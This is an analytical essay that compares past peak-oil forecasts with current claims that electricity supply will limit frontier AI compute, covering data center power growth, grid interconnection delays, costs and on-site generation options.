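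Campbell and Laherrère allowed for 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over 60 years, thinking mainly of tar sands and heavy oil, but doubted that the industry could find the time and money to expand production quickly enough. They had a point about time. Prices started rising in 2003, but US production did not turn up until 2009, six years later, and did not pass its 1970 peak until 2018, after 15 years. Counted from 2008, when oil reached $100, the lags are one year and ten years. The count from 2003 is probably the better guide, since companies could respond as prices rose, but neither count isolates the effect of price. The US oil price fell by nearly half in 2015, and production still set a new record three years later, which suggests that drillers had also learned to produce tight oil more cheaply.

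In June 2011, when US oil output had already been rising for two years, a writer on a website popular with peak oil supporters still described the industry as "fraccing very tight rocks to squeeze oil out by the drop".

The Hormuz disruption shows that oil production can respond weakly at first to a high price, even now that companies know how to produce tight oil. The EIA expects Brent crude, the main international benchmark, to average $96 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025. It expects US production to rise by only about 1.5 percent in 2026 and a further 3 percent in 2027.

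### Demand that slowed, and coal that lost its buyers

The rapid growth that had made Hubbert's dates insensitive to errors in the total ended after the 1970s. By Deming's figures, world production rose about 1.1 percent a year between 1977 and 2018, or less if the later figure includes extra liquids. The world produced roughly 1,100 billion barrels over those 41 years. If production had kept growing at 7 percent a year, that would have taken 22 years.

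High prices were a large part of the reason. Demand fell by more than a tenth after the price shock of 1979 and took 17 years to recover. Forecasters who dismissed peak oil misjudged demand as well. In 1998 the EIA expected the world to use about 40 billion barrels a year by 2020, or 110 million a day. Supply was still below that level in 2025, and a shortage was not the cause.

Slower demand alone can also produce a peak. McCabe's example is Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal once widely used to heat homes. The figures appear in the USGS's *The Use of Historical Production Data to Predict Future Coal Production Rates*. Annual production grew for 70 years, peaked at 99.7 million tons in 1917, reached a smaller peak during the Second World War and had fallen to 5 million tons or less by the 1990s. Pennsylvania had produced a total of 2.8 billion tons by 1917 and 5.5 billion by 1995. A follower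 of Hubbert who doubled the 1917 total would have predicted 5.6 billion tons and been almost exactly right.

But plenty of anthracite remained. A 1984 study for the US Bureau of Mines estimated 19 billion tons, more than three times what companies had mined in two centuries. McCabe attributes the decline to falling demand. The USGS gives more weight to mining conditions. Companies took the thick, accessible seams first, and much of the rest lies in steep, folded ground that modern machinery can't easily reach. Both explanations can be true, since anthracite became expensive to mine while its customers could buy cheaper fuels. Without those alternatives, customers would presumably have paid more and the industry would have dug deeper.

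A bell-shaped production curve is therefore poor evidence that a resource is running out. Anthracite's curve depended on the price of other fuels, which Hubbert's equation leaves out. McCabe distinguishes a closed market, where the price of a single energy source must eventually rise as it depletes, from an open market, where competition between sources keeps prices stable or lowers them. He thought the world in 1998 was close to an open market. Oil production, like anthracite production, may eventually decline because of competition from other energy sources. The IEA reports that electric vehicles and better fuel efficiency are already slowing the recovery of road fuel demand after the 2026 disruption, and Deming expects a gradual shift to nuclear energy to cause the final peak in world oil production.

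### Testing the bell curve on 139 regions

One or two examples cannot show how well the Hubbert curve describes oil production in general. In 2007 Adam Brandt, then at the University of California, Berkeley, tested it on 139 production histories, ranging from single US states to groups of countries.

Brandt compared a bell curve, a linear model and an exponential model. In the linear model, production rises and falls along straight lines. In the exponential model, it grows by a constant percentage each year and then shrinks by a constant percentage, which gives a sharp peak. Each model had a symmetric version and an asymmetric one, in which production could rise and fall at different rates. The asymmetric versions have an extra parameter, so they are almost certain to fit more closely. To compare all six versions fairly, he scored them with Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a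 close fit and penalizes each parameter.

Production in most places did rise and fall in a fairly simple way, and only 16 of the 139 histories clearly failed to match any of the models. When Brandt allowed only symmetric curves, the bell was the best model for 59 regions, and the linear and exponential shapes were best for 26 each. When he allowed asymmetry, the asymmetric exponential was the best model for 25 regions and the asymmetric bell for 14. The bell curve describes many histories reasonably well, but these results don't establish it as a law.

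The results on symmetry were clearer. Production had declined more slowly than it had grown in 67 of the 74 regions past their peak. Weighted by production, growth averaged about 6 percent a year and decline about 2 percent.

If production grows at 6 percent a year until the peak and then falls at 2 percent a year forever, the peak comes when only a quarter of the oil is gone. Production before the peak adds up to about 17 times the peak year's output (1/0.06), and production after it adds up to 50 times (1/0.02). Real production doesn't change at such constant rates, and one study of 18 countries past their peak found that they had used 54 percent of their oil on average when decline began. But the study measured that share against estimates of total oil, which tend to rise, and the share falls when they do. Sorrell and colleagues conclude that most regions peaked well before the halfway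 point.

If production peaks before half the oil has been extracted, a forecaster who knew the correct total and expected the peak at the halfway mark would have predicted it too late. The world forecasts were too early, so their assumption of symmetry cannot explain the error. It would even have offset some of the error from assuming totals that were too low and growth that was too fast. The assumption did mislead forecasters about the decline, which was usually gentler than the curve implied.

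Brandt also disputes the usual justification for the bell curve. Laherrère had appealed to the central limit theorem, a statistical result that the sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell shape. Brandt replies that oil fields are not independent, and that world production has been much too irregular to be the sum of thousands of unrelated fields.

His sample has a limitation that nobody could have seen in 2007, when any observer would have counted the United States as past its peak. A curve that closely fits a past rise and fall shows only that production has fallen so far, and Brandt warns that models that fit the past well often forecast badly. He thinks simple curves can still predict the decade of a peak if the estimate of total recoverable oil is right.

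### The defenders' case

Supporters of the peak oil forecasts make four points in reply, and each is at least partly true.

The defenders begin with the United States. In his higher case, Hubbert predicted 14 years in advance that production would peak in about 1970, and the decline that followed lasted 38 years. Few long-range forecasts do as well, and the theory worked for anyone making plans in 1975 or 1995. However, the date was more accurate than the rest of the curve. Resilience's *The US crude production peak is not symmetrical* (2011), a post by someone who had used symmetrical curves himself, observed that US production 40 years after the peak was about twice what it had been 40 years before it. A symmetrical curve would have made the two equal. The gap had opened before tight oil contributed much, and the writer suggested that higher prices might explain it.

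The defenders' best evidence concerns conventional oil. In 2004 John Hallock and colleagues published 36 scenarios of future production, built up from 46 countries, with world totals between 1.9 and 3.9 trillion barrels. The scenarios put the start of the decline anywhere from 2004 to 2053. *Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil* (Hallock, Wu and colleagues, 2014) compared them with actual production through 2012. Conventional production had started to decline in 2005, and the scenarios with the lowest total fitted best, while those with middle and high totals were far too optimistic. This is a fairer test than fitting a curve to past production, because the scenarios were published before the production they were tested against.

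The result depends on a narrow definition. Hallock and colleagues left out very heavy oil, oil from water more than 500 meters deep, and some other categories, which together made up about a tenth of the crude oil produced in 2008. Heavy and deepwater oil were among the sources where production was growing. A decline in what remains could mean that ordinary fields were running down, or that companies had found better places to invest, much as Pennsylvania's customers had found better fuels. The price record supports the defenders. Oil prices rose steadily between 2005 and mid-2008, which gave owners of ordinary fields a strong reason to produce more, but as a group they did not. OPEC's restraint may explain some of that, but conventional oil production was evidently hard to expand, as Campbell and Laherrère had predicted.

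"The End of Cheap Oil" failed as a forecast of the world's fuel supply. Laherrère came close to claiming that the forecast was right in *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"* (2008), where he said the article's main weakness was its restriction to conventional oil. But the article's graph of world production also included unconventional oil, and its model showed a lasting decline in the two together within ten years. The article also said that supply would fail to keep up with demand. Readers who took it as a forecast of the world's fuel supply therefore read it correctly.

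The third point is the price of oil. In *Looking back 10 years*, written when oil had just passed $100, Campbell (2008) argued that events had largely borne the article out. Prices had risen tenfold in a decade, but a price rise shows only that supply is short of demand at the moment, and this one was already paying for the wells that would end the shortage. Campbell could also point to the North Sea, where British production peaked in 1999 and Norwegian production in 2001, close to the dates he and Laherrère had given. He added that the peak would not be evident until some years after it had happened, which is true but also meant that no production figure could count against his forecast for years.

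McCabe's forecast was also wrong about prices, which shows that a critic of peak oil could be right about quantities and still misjudge cost. In 1998 he saw little reason to expect a significant long-term rise in fossil fuel prices over the next few decades, but oil spent much of the following two decades at several times its 1998 price.

The defenders' last argument is strongest on price, because the oil that filled the gap was more expensive. In 2025, before the war, Brent averaged $69. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so the $20 oil of Laherrère's forecast would cost about $40 in today's money. Oil was unusually cheap in the late 1990s, which makes the increase look larger, but the claim in the article's title has held up better than the date it predicted. Individual fields also do deplete. Sorrell and colleagues estimated that output from existing fields falls by at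 least 4 percent a year, so the industry must add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity annually to keep total output level. Over the 16 years to 2025 that comes to 48 million barrels a day, nearly half of present supply. The industry added that capacity and increased total output as well, but a curve of production over time does not show how much this cost.

Both sides have drawn larger conclusions from this record than it supports. Bardi (2018), in *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later*, concedes that the forecasters got the date of the world peak wrong and misjudged unconventional oil, but maintains that the data never gave a compelling reason to reject the theory. He blames its rejection on economists' faith in growth. Deming blames its popularity on Hubbert's enthusiasm for technocracy, a 1930s movement that wanted engineers to run society. People's motives for accepting or rejecting the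 theory are not evidence of how much oil there is. Deming also opens with the day in April 2020 when the price of an oil futures contract fell below zero, which he calls a symbolic stake in the theory's heart. The price fell because of a storage problem during the pandemic, as he more or less acknowledges, and oil was back above $100 two years later.

Critics and defenders also disagree about how the forecasts affected policy. Deming argues that false fears of scarcity led governments to waste money on alternatives, though he admits the cost is hard to quantify. Bardi complains that decision-makers ignored a valuable warning. The forecasts' influence seems to have varied by decade. Carter built an energy policy on the belief that oil was running out, but in 2009 Sorrell and colleagues found that the second wave had had relatively little influence on policy and that most governments showed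 little concern.

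## The view that power supply will limit frontier compute

The case for a power limit is mainly about speed. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has been doubling every ten months, while American power plants that opened in 2025 typically took five years from connection request to commercial operation. People who hold this view think power plants, lines and transformers can't be supplied as fast as chips, so companies with the money and the chips will have to wait for power. Few of them think electricity is running out, as peak oil forecasters thought oil was.

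### How fast AI's power use is growing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measured the ten-month doubling since mid-2024, which amounts to about 2.3-fold growth a year. It also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The two rates are consistent because chips have been getting about 40 percent more efficient each year, and 2.3 times 1.4 is about 3.2. In August 2024 the largest site was a Google data center with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. By June 2025 the record was 300,000, at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

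Growth used to be a little slower. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. The faster trend is based on only two years of records. It may also change as Epoch AI finds more sites, because the tracker described in the group's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

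Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, all the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, equivalent to a constant load of 55 gigawatts. Their consumption grew 17 percent from 2024, while consumption by AI-focused data centers grew 50 percent. Using satellites, the IEA also found that the capacity of "AI factories", its name for advanced data centers designed specifically for AI, had more than tripled in 18 months.

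### The power a training run needs

The power a training run needs depends on how much computing it involves, how efficient the chips are, how much electricity the rest of the data center uses, and how long the run lasts.

Suppose a run takes C calculations and a chip can do e calculations per joule at full speed. (A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second.) Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they do only a fraction u of the calculations they could, and for simplicity we can assume that they draw full power throughout. The chips then use C/(e × u) joules. Servers, networking and cooling multiply that by an overhead factor, k. Dividing by the length of the run in seconds, T, gives the power:

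power = (k × C) / (e × u × T)

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is a convenient example because outsiders know which chips xAI used and roughly how long training took. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates that training Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 calculations over perhaps 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds. EPRI is a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, and Epoch AI prepared the report's graphs. An H100 chip does about 10^15 calculations a second and draws 700 watts, so e is 1.43 × 10^12. Training runs typically achieve 30 to 40 percent of full speed. The rest of the server roughly doubles the chips' power use, and cooling and other building loads add another 10 to 30 percent. With u at 0.4 and k at 2.2 (2 × 1.1), the formula gives 149 megawatts.

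The data center in Memphis where xAI trained Grok 3 had at least 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts. The formula's estimate is close to that capacity, but this is only limited support for the formula. Outsiders probably worked out the number of calculations from the chips and the training time, and with u at 0.3 the formula gives 198 megawatts, more than the site could draw. Still, the formula gets the scale right, and that scale is far above the 22 megawatts OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 two years earlier.

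Because the formula only multiplies and divides, growth rates combine in the same way. In EPRI's example, training compute grows fourfold a year, runs get 26 percent longer and chips get 40 percent more efficient, while k and u stay constant:

4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27

At that rate, the 150 megawatts of early 2025 would become 9 gigawatts by early 2030. Over five years, small changes in the inputs greatly change the result. If runs stopped getting longer, the same growth in compute would require 29 gigawatts. If compute tripled each year instead of quadrupling, 2.1 gigawatts would be enough.

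Training runs probably can't keep getting longer. Many recent frontier runs lasted close to 100 days, and at 26 percent growth a year they would last 400 days within six years. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later and finished at the same time. EPRI therefore expects run lengths to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year, which helps raise its central estimate of power growth to 2.6-fold. It acknowledges that companies might instead accept slower growth in compute, which would avoid the extra demand for power.

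### Projections for 2030

EPRI and the IEA have both projected data centers' electricity demand for 2030. The IEA's latest figures come from its *World Energy Outlook*, published on November 19, 2026. Data centers could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA's earlier report projected 950.

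| | 2025 | 2030 | Multiplied each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (EPRI) | 0.1–0.15 GW | 4–16 GW | 2.2–2.9 |
| US AI capacity (EPRI) | 5 GW | over 50 GW | 1.6–1.7 |
| World AI capacity (EPRI) | 10 GW | over 100 GW | 1.6–1.7 |
| Electricity use, all data centers (IEA) | 485 TWh | about 1,000 TWh | 1.16 |
| Electricity use, AI-focused data centers (IEA) | – | three times 2025 | 1.25 |

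EPRI estimated growth in the world total by several methods, including from chip production and from companies' investment plans, and got similar answers. It then assumed half the capacity would be in the United States.

EPRI's starting point of 10 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 is already out of date, since Epoch AI later estimated 30 gigawatts for the end of that year. Growing 70 percent in a year would have brought the total to only 17 gigawatts, so either capacity grew much faster than EPRI expected or EPRI's first estimate was too low. From 30 gigawatts, capacity would need to grow only 27 percent a year to reach 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. At 64 percent a year, the rate EPRI derived from the stock of Nvidia chips, it would pass 350 gigawatts, more than a quarter of current US generating capacity.

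The IEA expects something closer to the slower path. Tripling in five years means growing 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate for AI-focused data centers. The agency says that bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely despite booming investment, and that demand could be higher after 2030 if manufacturers expand. It is therefore forecasting a delay, and power is only one of the causes. The IEA also lists a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. While companies are short of chips, extra electricity would not give them much more compute.

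The news article *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) attributes the doubling to AI data centers, but it applies to all data centers, and the IEA's earlier report has the AI-focused ones tripling. The article also presents power grids, rather than chips, as the real bottleneck, a sharper distinction than the IEA drew in that report. It says 93 large AI factories would have a capacity of around 50 gigawatts, which it compares to adding another Great Britain to the world's grids.

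EPRI's projections show how much power companies would need if recent trends continued. EPRI did not model in detail how much suppliers could deliver, and it says it is unclear whether a 10-gigawatt training run is feasible by 2030. High projected demand is evidence of a limit only if supply grows more slowly. EPRI also expects fourfold growth in training compute to end by the 2030s almost regardless of power, because costs are roughly doubling every year too.

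### Why supply grows more slowly

A company can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less, according to Epoch AI (2025), and xAI built the first phase of its Memphis site in 122 days. New power plants take much longer to start running, with a median of five years according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center. Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026) compares that median with the two years that data center developers typically ask for.

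If the recent pace continued, the largest data center's power needs would double six times in five years, reaching 64 times today's level by the time a plant requested today began operating. EPRI's range for the largest training run implies growth on about that scale. Even if growth is far slower, a utility has to commit to plants and power lines long before it knows how much its customers will need.

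The median is imperfect evidence. It covers plants whose developers applied around 2020, before grid operators changed their rules. It also measures the wait for power plants, while data centers have a separate queue and need new plants only where the grid has no spare capacity.

Those who expect a power limit reply that the spare capacity is disappearing. US electricity use hardly grew between 2005 and 2023, and Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, now projects that summer peak demand will rise by more than 224 gigawatts over ten years, up from about 133 in its projection a year earlier. Some of the data centers behind that increase may never open, but grid operators already report shortfalls. ERCOT, which runs most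 of the Texas grid, forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, and in 2025 PJM failed to buy as much future capacity as it expected to need, Works in Progress reports.

Data centers are likely to strain some regional power systems more than others. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, divided each region's projected data center demand in 2030 by its generating capacity. The ratio was nearly 0.5 for Ireland and above 0.25 for Oregon, but below 0.1 for Texas. These results depend on assumed growth rates and on estimates of where firms will build, which a language model drew from company, policy and media documents. One of the researchers works at Meta. The low ratio for Texas is compatible with its grid operator's forecast of a shortage, because much of a region's capacity may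 be unavailable when demand peaks.

Manufacturers of power plant equipment are struggling to keep up with demand. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch. The increase shows that many buyers are competing for the same factories, though it doesn't show how late a turbine ordered today would arrive. The shortage also makes it harder for data centers to bypass the grid by generating power on site, the most obvious alternative, because on-site generation needs turbines too. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant must install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses, to keep running when a generator fails or demand swings.

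Transformer supply is also under pressure. By 2027, a refrigerator-sized rack of AI servers could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The IEA expects this to test how quickly makers of transformers and power electronics can expand. Some of this equipment depends on inputs from a few producers, notably in China, so a trade dispute could make buyers wait longer.

Epoch AI argues that larger computing projects have longer lead times. It estimates that buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a data center takes one or two years, and building a very large data center or power plant takes two or three. A new chip factory takes four or five. Each tenfold increase in computing capacity therefore adds roughly a year between planning a project and using it. These delays accumulate because investors also want to see returns from one step before paying for a much larger one. OpenAI's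 2025 spending trend implied a trillion-dollar stock of compute in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected it in about 2035 because of the delays.

In this argument, power is only one of the delays, and not the longest. But two or three years is optimistic for a large power plant. Epoch AI chose that figure from the low end of the historical range for construction, two to six years, reasoning that demand from AI would overcome some of the usual obstacles. If a plant takes the five years that Berkeley Lab found, it takes as long as a new chip factory.

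### Higher prices and local opposition

The best evidence for a rising cost comes from PJM, whose grid stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In its capacity auctions, PJM pays power plants to promise to be available when demand is high, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. The total rose from $2.2 billion in 2024 to $14.7 billion in 2025. We would expect jumps like this when supply can't respond quickly.

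Slow connections were a large part of the problem. Many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in PJM's interconnection queue for five years or more. Works in Progress reports that if PJM had connected 30 percent of them, the auction would have cost 63 percent less. The region's electricity buyers would still have faced a bill of $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's, so by this estimate the queue accounts for about three-quarters of the increase.

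Data centers don't pay all of that cost. In a study described in Arshad (2026), *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17 percent around Dallas and Fort Worth. Across four grids, data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs associated with their growth. Wholesale prices make up only 30 to 50 percent of a household's bill, so bills rise by a smaller percentage, but people have noticed the increase.

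Even when companies can cover the cost of power, voters can delay them by refusing to let them build. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area, as did 70 percent of those under 30. The survey is probably the better guide to opinion, because measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized. Still, 61 percent opposition is enough to win most local votes.

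A local ban or moratorium doesn't stop a company from building in the next county. The effect on frontier compute depends on how many places refuse, and on whether they include the few that have spare power, land and good transmission lines. If most of those few refused permanently, opposition could nearly cap frontier compute, at least within one country. The evidence so far suggests a milder effect. The IEA counts community resistance among the pressures on new projects, but its central projection is still that data centers' electricity use will double.

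### Who expects a limit, and what kind

People who work with the grid mostly describe the problem as a delay. Gramlich calls it a "mismatch in timing". He expects some customers won't get the service they want "at least until the system can catch up", but he doesn't predict widespread blackouts, because utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably. A data center may have to wait years for full service or agree to let the utility interrupt its power when the grid is under strain. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 percent of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules that developers hope for. PJM's chief executive has called for more to be built, saying, "We need capacity – a lot of capacity".

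All of them have some stake in the subject. Consultants and insurers gain business when clients worry about the grid. A grid operator takes the blame for a blackout but rarely for having too many power plants, so it has reason to be cautious. PJM also has the slowest queue of any US grid, according to Works in Progress, and may prefer to talk about a shortage of plants rather than its own delays.

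Company heads make broader claims. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters "if we could get the energy to do it", which describes a present shortage and is consistent with a delay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that the supply of energy would determine how plentiful AI could become. He could have meant that energy would set a ceiling on AI or that it would add to the cost. Jensen Huang has said that every future data center will be power-limited. This makes most sense as a claim about a ceiling at each site, because once a data center is using its whole power connection, its owner can get more computing from it only by using the power more efficiently.

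A power shortage would be good for Nvidia, since customers short of power have a reason to replace old chips with more efficient ones. OpenAI and Meta would benefit if governments made it easier to build power plants and connect to the grid. But executives at these companies also know what their companies have tried and failed to buy, which outsiders mostly don't, so their statements are some evidence of a shortage, though much weaker evidence of how long it will last.

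*Could data center growth halt by 2030?* (Amir, 2026) reports the view of Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, that access to power, rather than chips, might be the bottleneck for AI by 2030. The headline refers to a possible halt, which would mean a ceiling on capacity, but a bottleneck is only the scarcest input and can still grow. If power supply grows by 25 percent a year and everything else could grow by 50 percent, power is the bottleneck and AI capacity still triples in five years.

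The insurance broker Howden found that power to data centers has grown by an average of 19 percent a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2 percent a year. The headline of Arshad's article presents these long-run averages as current growth rates. EPRI reports slower growth for recent years, with US data center demand doubling between 2018 and 2023, or about 15 percent a year.

The comparison also ignores the difference in size between the two quantities. Data centers took about 5 percent of US grid capacity in 2025, so growth of 19 percent adds demand equal to about 1 percent of the grid, while the grid itself grows by 2 percent. But at Howden's rates, data centers would use two-thirds of all the capacity added between 2025 and 2030, and from about 2030 their demand would grow by more each year than total grid capacity. That would leave a third of the added capacity for other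 uses, such as electric vehicles, heating and factories, which Gramlich expects to account for about half of new electricity demand. That shortfall is a stronger argument for a limit than the fact that data centers are growing ten times as fast as the grid.

Howden also estimated that data centers would have to get up to 58 percent of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from outside the grid by 2030. It assumed that their share of grid capacity would stay at 5 percent, and that assumption and the two growth rates are enough to produce a figure of 54 percent. If the share is allowed to grow, it reaches about 11 percent and data centers need no off-grid power. Berkeley Lab similarly projects that data centers will use nearly 12 percent of US electricity by 2030. Howden itself considers the 58 percent figure unlikely, although it earns money when companies insure against risks like these.

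## The view that higher spending will find the power

Some researchers accept that the grid is slow but doubt that power will hold AI back. In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued in an essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the group's.

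The argument is that electricity is cheap compared with AI chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can also pay far more than usual for power, including power from sources too expensive for ordinary customers. Ostrovsky, who restated this argument for Epoch AI in July 2026, thinks the United States will "probably" increase supply in line with demand from AI data centers, which could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

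Ostrovsky adds that inflation-adjusted US electricity prices have been roughly flat since the early 2000s. This is weak support because demand also hardly grew in those years, so the prices don't show how supply responds to rapid growth. The case depends on the cost figures and on how much power each source could deliver.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives prices for a hypothetical ten-gigawatt project that allow a rough check. At those prices, a one-gigawatt site would need $15 billion for about 5,100 racks of servers at $3 million each, and $9 billion for buildings at about $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment, for a total of $24 billion. A real project looks more expensive. Gillett's *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026) puts the 1.2-gigawatt data center in Abilene, Texas, at well over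 $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt.

Complex Systems' *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist* gives such equipment a useful life of five to six years, which is partly a guess and partly an accounting convention. The two totals come to $4.8 billion and $6.7 billion a year when spread over five years. The site would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at full power. The average US price, adjusted for inflation, has stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, though large industrial customers generally pay much less.

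| Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly electricity bill | Share of total cost, $24 billion site | Share of total cost, $33 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 cents | $0.7 billion | 12% | 9% |
| 15 cents | $1.3 billion | 21% | 16% |
| 30 cents | $2.6 billion | 35% | 28% |

These shares are approximate. Buildings last longer than five years, so the calculation overstates their yearly cost, but it leaves out interest and staff costs. It also assumes the site always runs at full power, which overstates the electricity bill.

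Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing at the prices industry pays. Doubling the price from 7.5 to 15 cents would raise that cost by only 9 to 12 percent. Quadrupling it would raise the cost by 27 to 36 percent, which a company might still accept to avoid a long wait. Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimates that each quarter's delay to a one-gigawatt data center costs about $10 billion in revenue, Xinhua reports. Huang sells the chips, so his estimate may be high, but even a fifth of it would exceed a quarter's electricity bill at any price in the table.

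Companies can afford expensive power only while investors expect AI to earn back its costs. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* put US spending on AI infrastructure at $400 billion a year in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track to earn $20 billion. Revenue has since grown quickly, by roughly tenfold a year at the fastest-growing company. If investors lost confidence, companies would stop bidding for costly power, but they would also need less of it.

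### Gas turbines at the data center

The best-known example of spending to get around grid limits is xAI's site in Memphis, where the company used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* describes how the site combined grid power with on-site generation, to which xAI added at least 20 more turbines in 2025. By October 2025, according to Epoch AI, the site was drawing on the grid when other demand was low and using its turbines at peak times. Developers generally treat on-site generation as a stopgap until they get a full grid connection.

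Turbines are cheap compared with chips. The Power Bill, an unsigned publication and so a weak source, gives about $600 per kilowatt for the turbine alone and says a complete plant costs well above that. If a plant costs three times as much as its turbines, one gigawatt of reliable supply would cost $2.3 billion to $3.1 billion before fuel, including the 30 to 70 percent of extra capacity that the IEA says an isolated site needs. That is 10 to 13 percent of the $24 billion for the site itself. Even if these figures are far off, cost is unlikely to rule out on-site gas.

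Delivery is the harder problem. The Power Bill puts the wait for turbines at about three years, but Horton (2026) writes in *AI is going to run out of power* that more than five years is now common for large ones. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports in *The Great Power Up* that manufacturers such as GE Vernova have orders extending into 2028–2030. Reciprocating engines, which work like a car's engine and are the usual alternative, are scarce too. Portable turbines like those xAI used also take longer to get as more data centers want them.

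High prices have already led companies to generate power from aircraft engines, a source few planners would have counted. In Mississippi, xAI has installed eight generators converted from aircraft engines, and other companies are starting to take engines from retired planes. Audun Martinsen, an analyst at the energy research firm Rystad, told Xinhua that the aim is to get power quickly whatever the cost or efficiency, and that a data center using converted engines could open in two years. A large new turbine would take much longer to arrive, but nobody in these accounts says how many gigawatts the retired engines could supply.

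Morgan Stanley expects US data centers to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to fall 70 gigawatts short. Buying power outside the usual channels, from gas generation, fuel cells and nuclear projects at data centers, would close slightly more than half of that gap, leaving a shortfall of 33 gigawatts. As Xinhua describes it, the calculation doesn't account for data centers cutting their demand when the grid is under strain, and it takes the 97 gigawatts as given.

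Large sites also need a pipeline. As of October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a permit for a gas pipeline to a large data center, and the project's willing and wealthy customer could not overrule them. In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause for events outside the parties' control. Oracle will delay its payments if the site doesn't open on schedule in 2028.

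Neighbors have reasons to object. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed its turbines, reportedly without pollution controls. A company can pay for controls or choose a remote site, but it may not find one with gas and permits. New York has imposed a moratorium on all new data centers, and two members of Congress have proposed a federal one for sites above 20 megawatts.

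### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power needs no pipeline and produces no exhaust, but a data center running on it needs generating capacity far above its own power demand. At a capacity factor of 20 percent, supplying a constant gigawatt takes five gigawatts of panels, or nearly ten million panels. Running the site through 16 hours without sun would also take 16 gigawatt-hours of battery storage.

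At illustrative installed prices of $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the panels would cost $5 billion and the batteries $3.2 billion. The total is about a third of the site's cost, or roughly the cost of six years of grid electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company in a hurry could pay that. But a run of cloudy days would empty the batteries, and Ostrovsky notes that those in use today typically discharge within a few hours. The operator would need backup generators, which would bring back part of the turbine problem, or would have to leave the chips idle.

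Supporters of this option stress its speed, as does the white paper *Offgrid AI*. Horton, who worked on energy policy in the British government for eight years, agrees that panels and batteries can be made quickly and thinks they could power a 100-megawatt data center. She rejects the idea for gigawatt sites because a private network of that size needs high-voltage transformers, just as the grid does, and these have recently taken five years or more to arrive. If she is right, buying more panels would not open a large site any sooner.

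### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

The largest estimate of available power involves no new plants. Grid operators build for the hours of highest demand, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Suppose a grid can serve 100 gigawatts, and demand exceeds 90 gigawatts in only 30 hours of the year. A new ten-gigawatt load would push the total above 100 only in those hours. If the load cut back enough during those hours, it could run normally for the other 8,730.

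Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) applied this reasoning to 22 grid areas that cover 95 percent of US demand. For each area, the researchers calculated the largest constant load it could add before total demand exceeded what planners had prepared for, if the new load could give up a small share of its yearly electricity. According to Utility Dive, the areas could take 76 gigawatts if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum use, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1 percent. The lower figure is about a tenth of the country's peak demand, according to Enlit's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study*.

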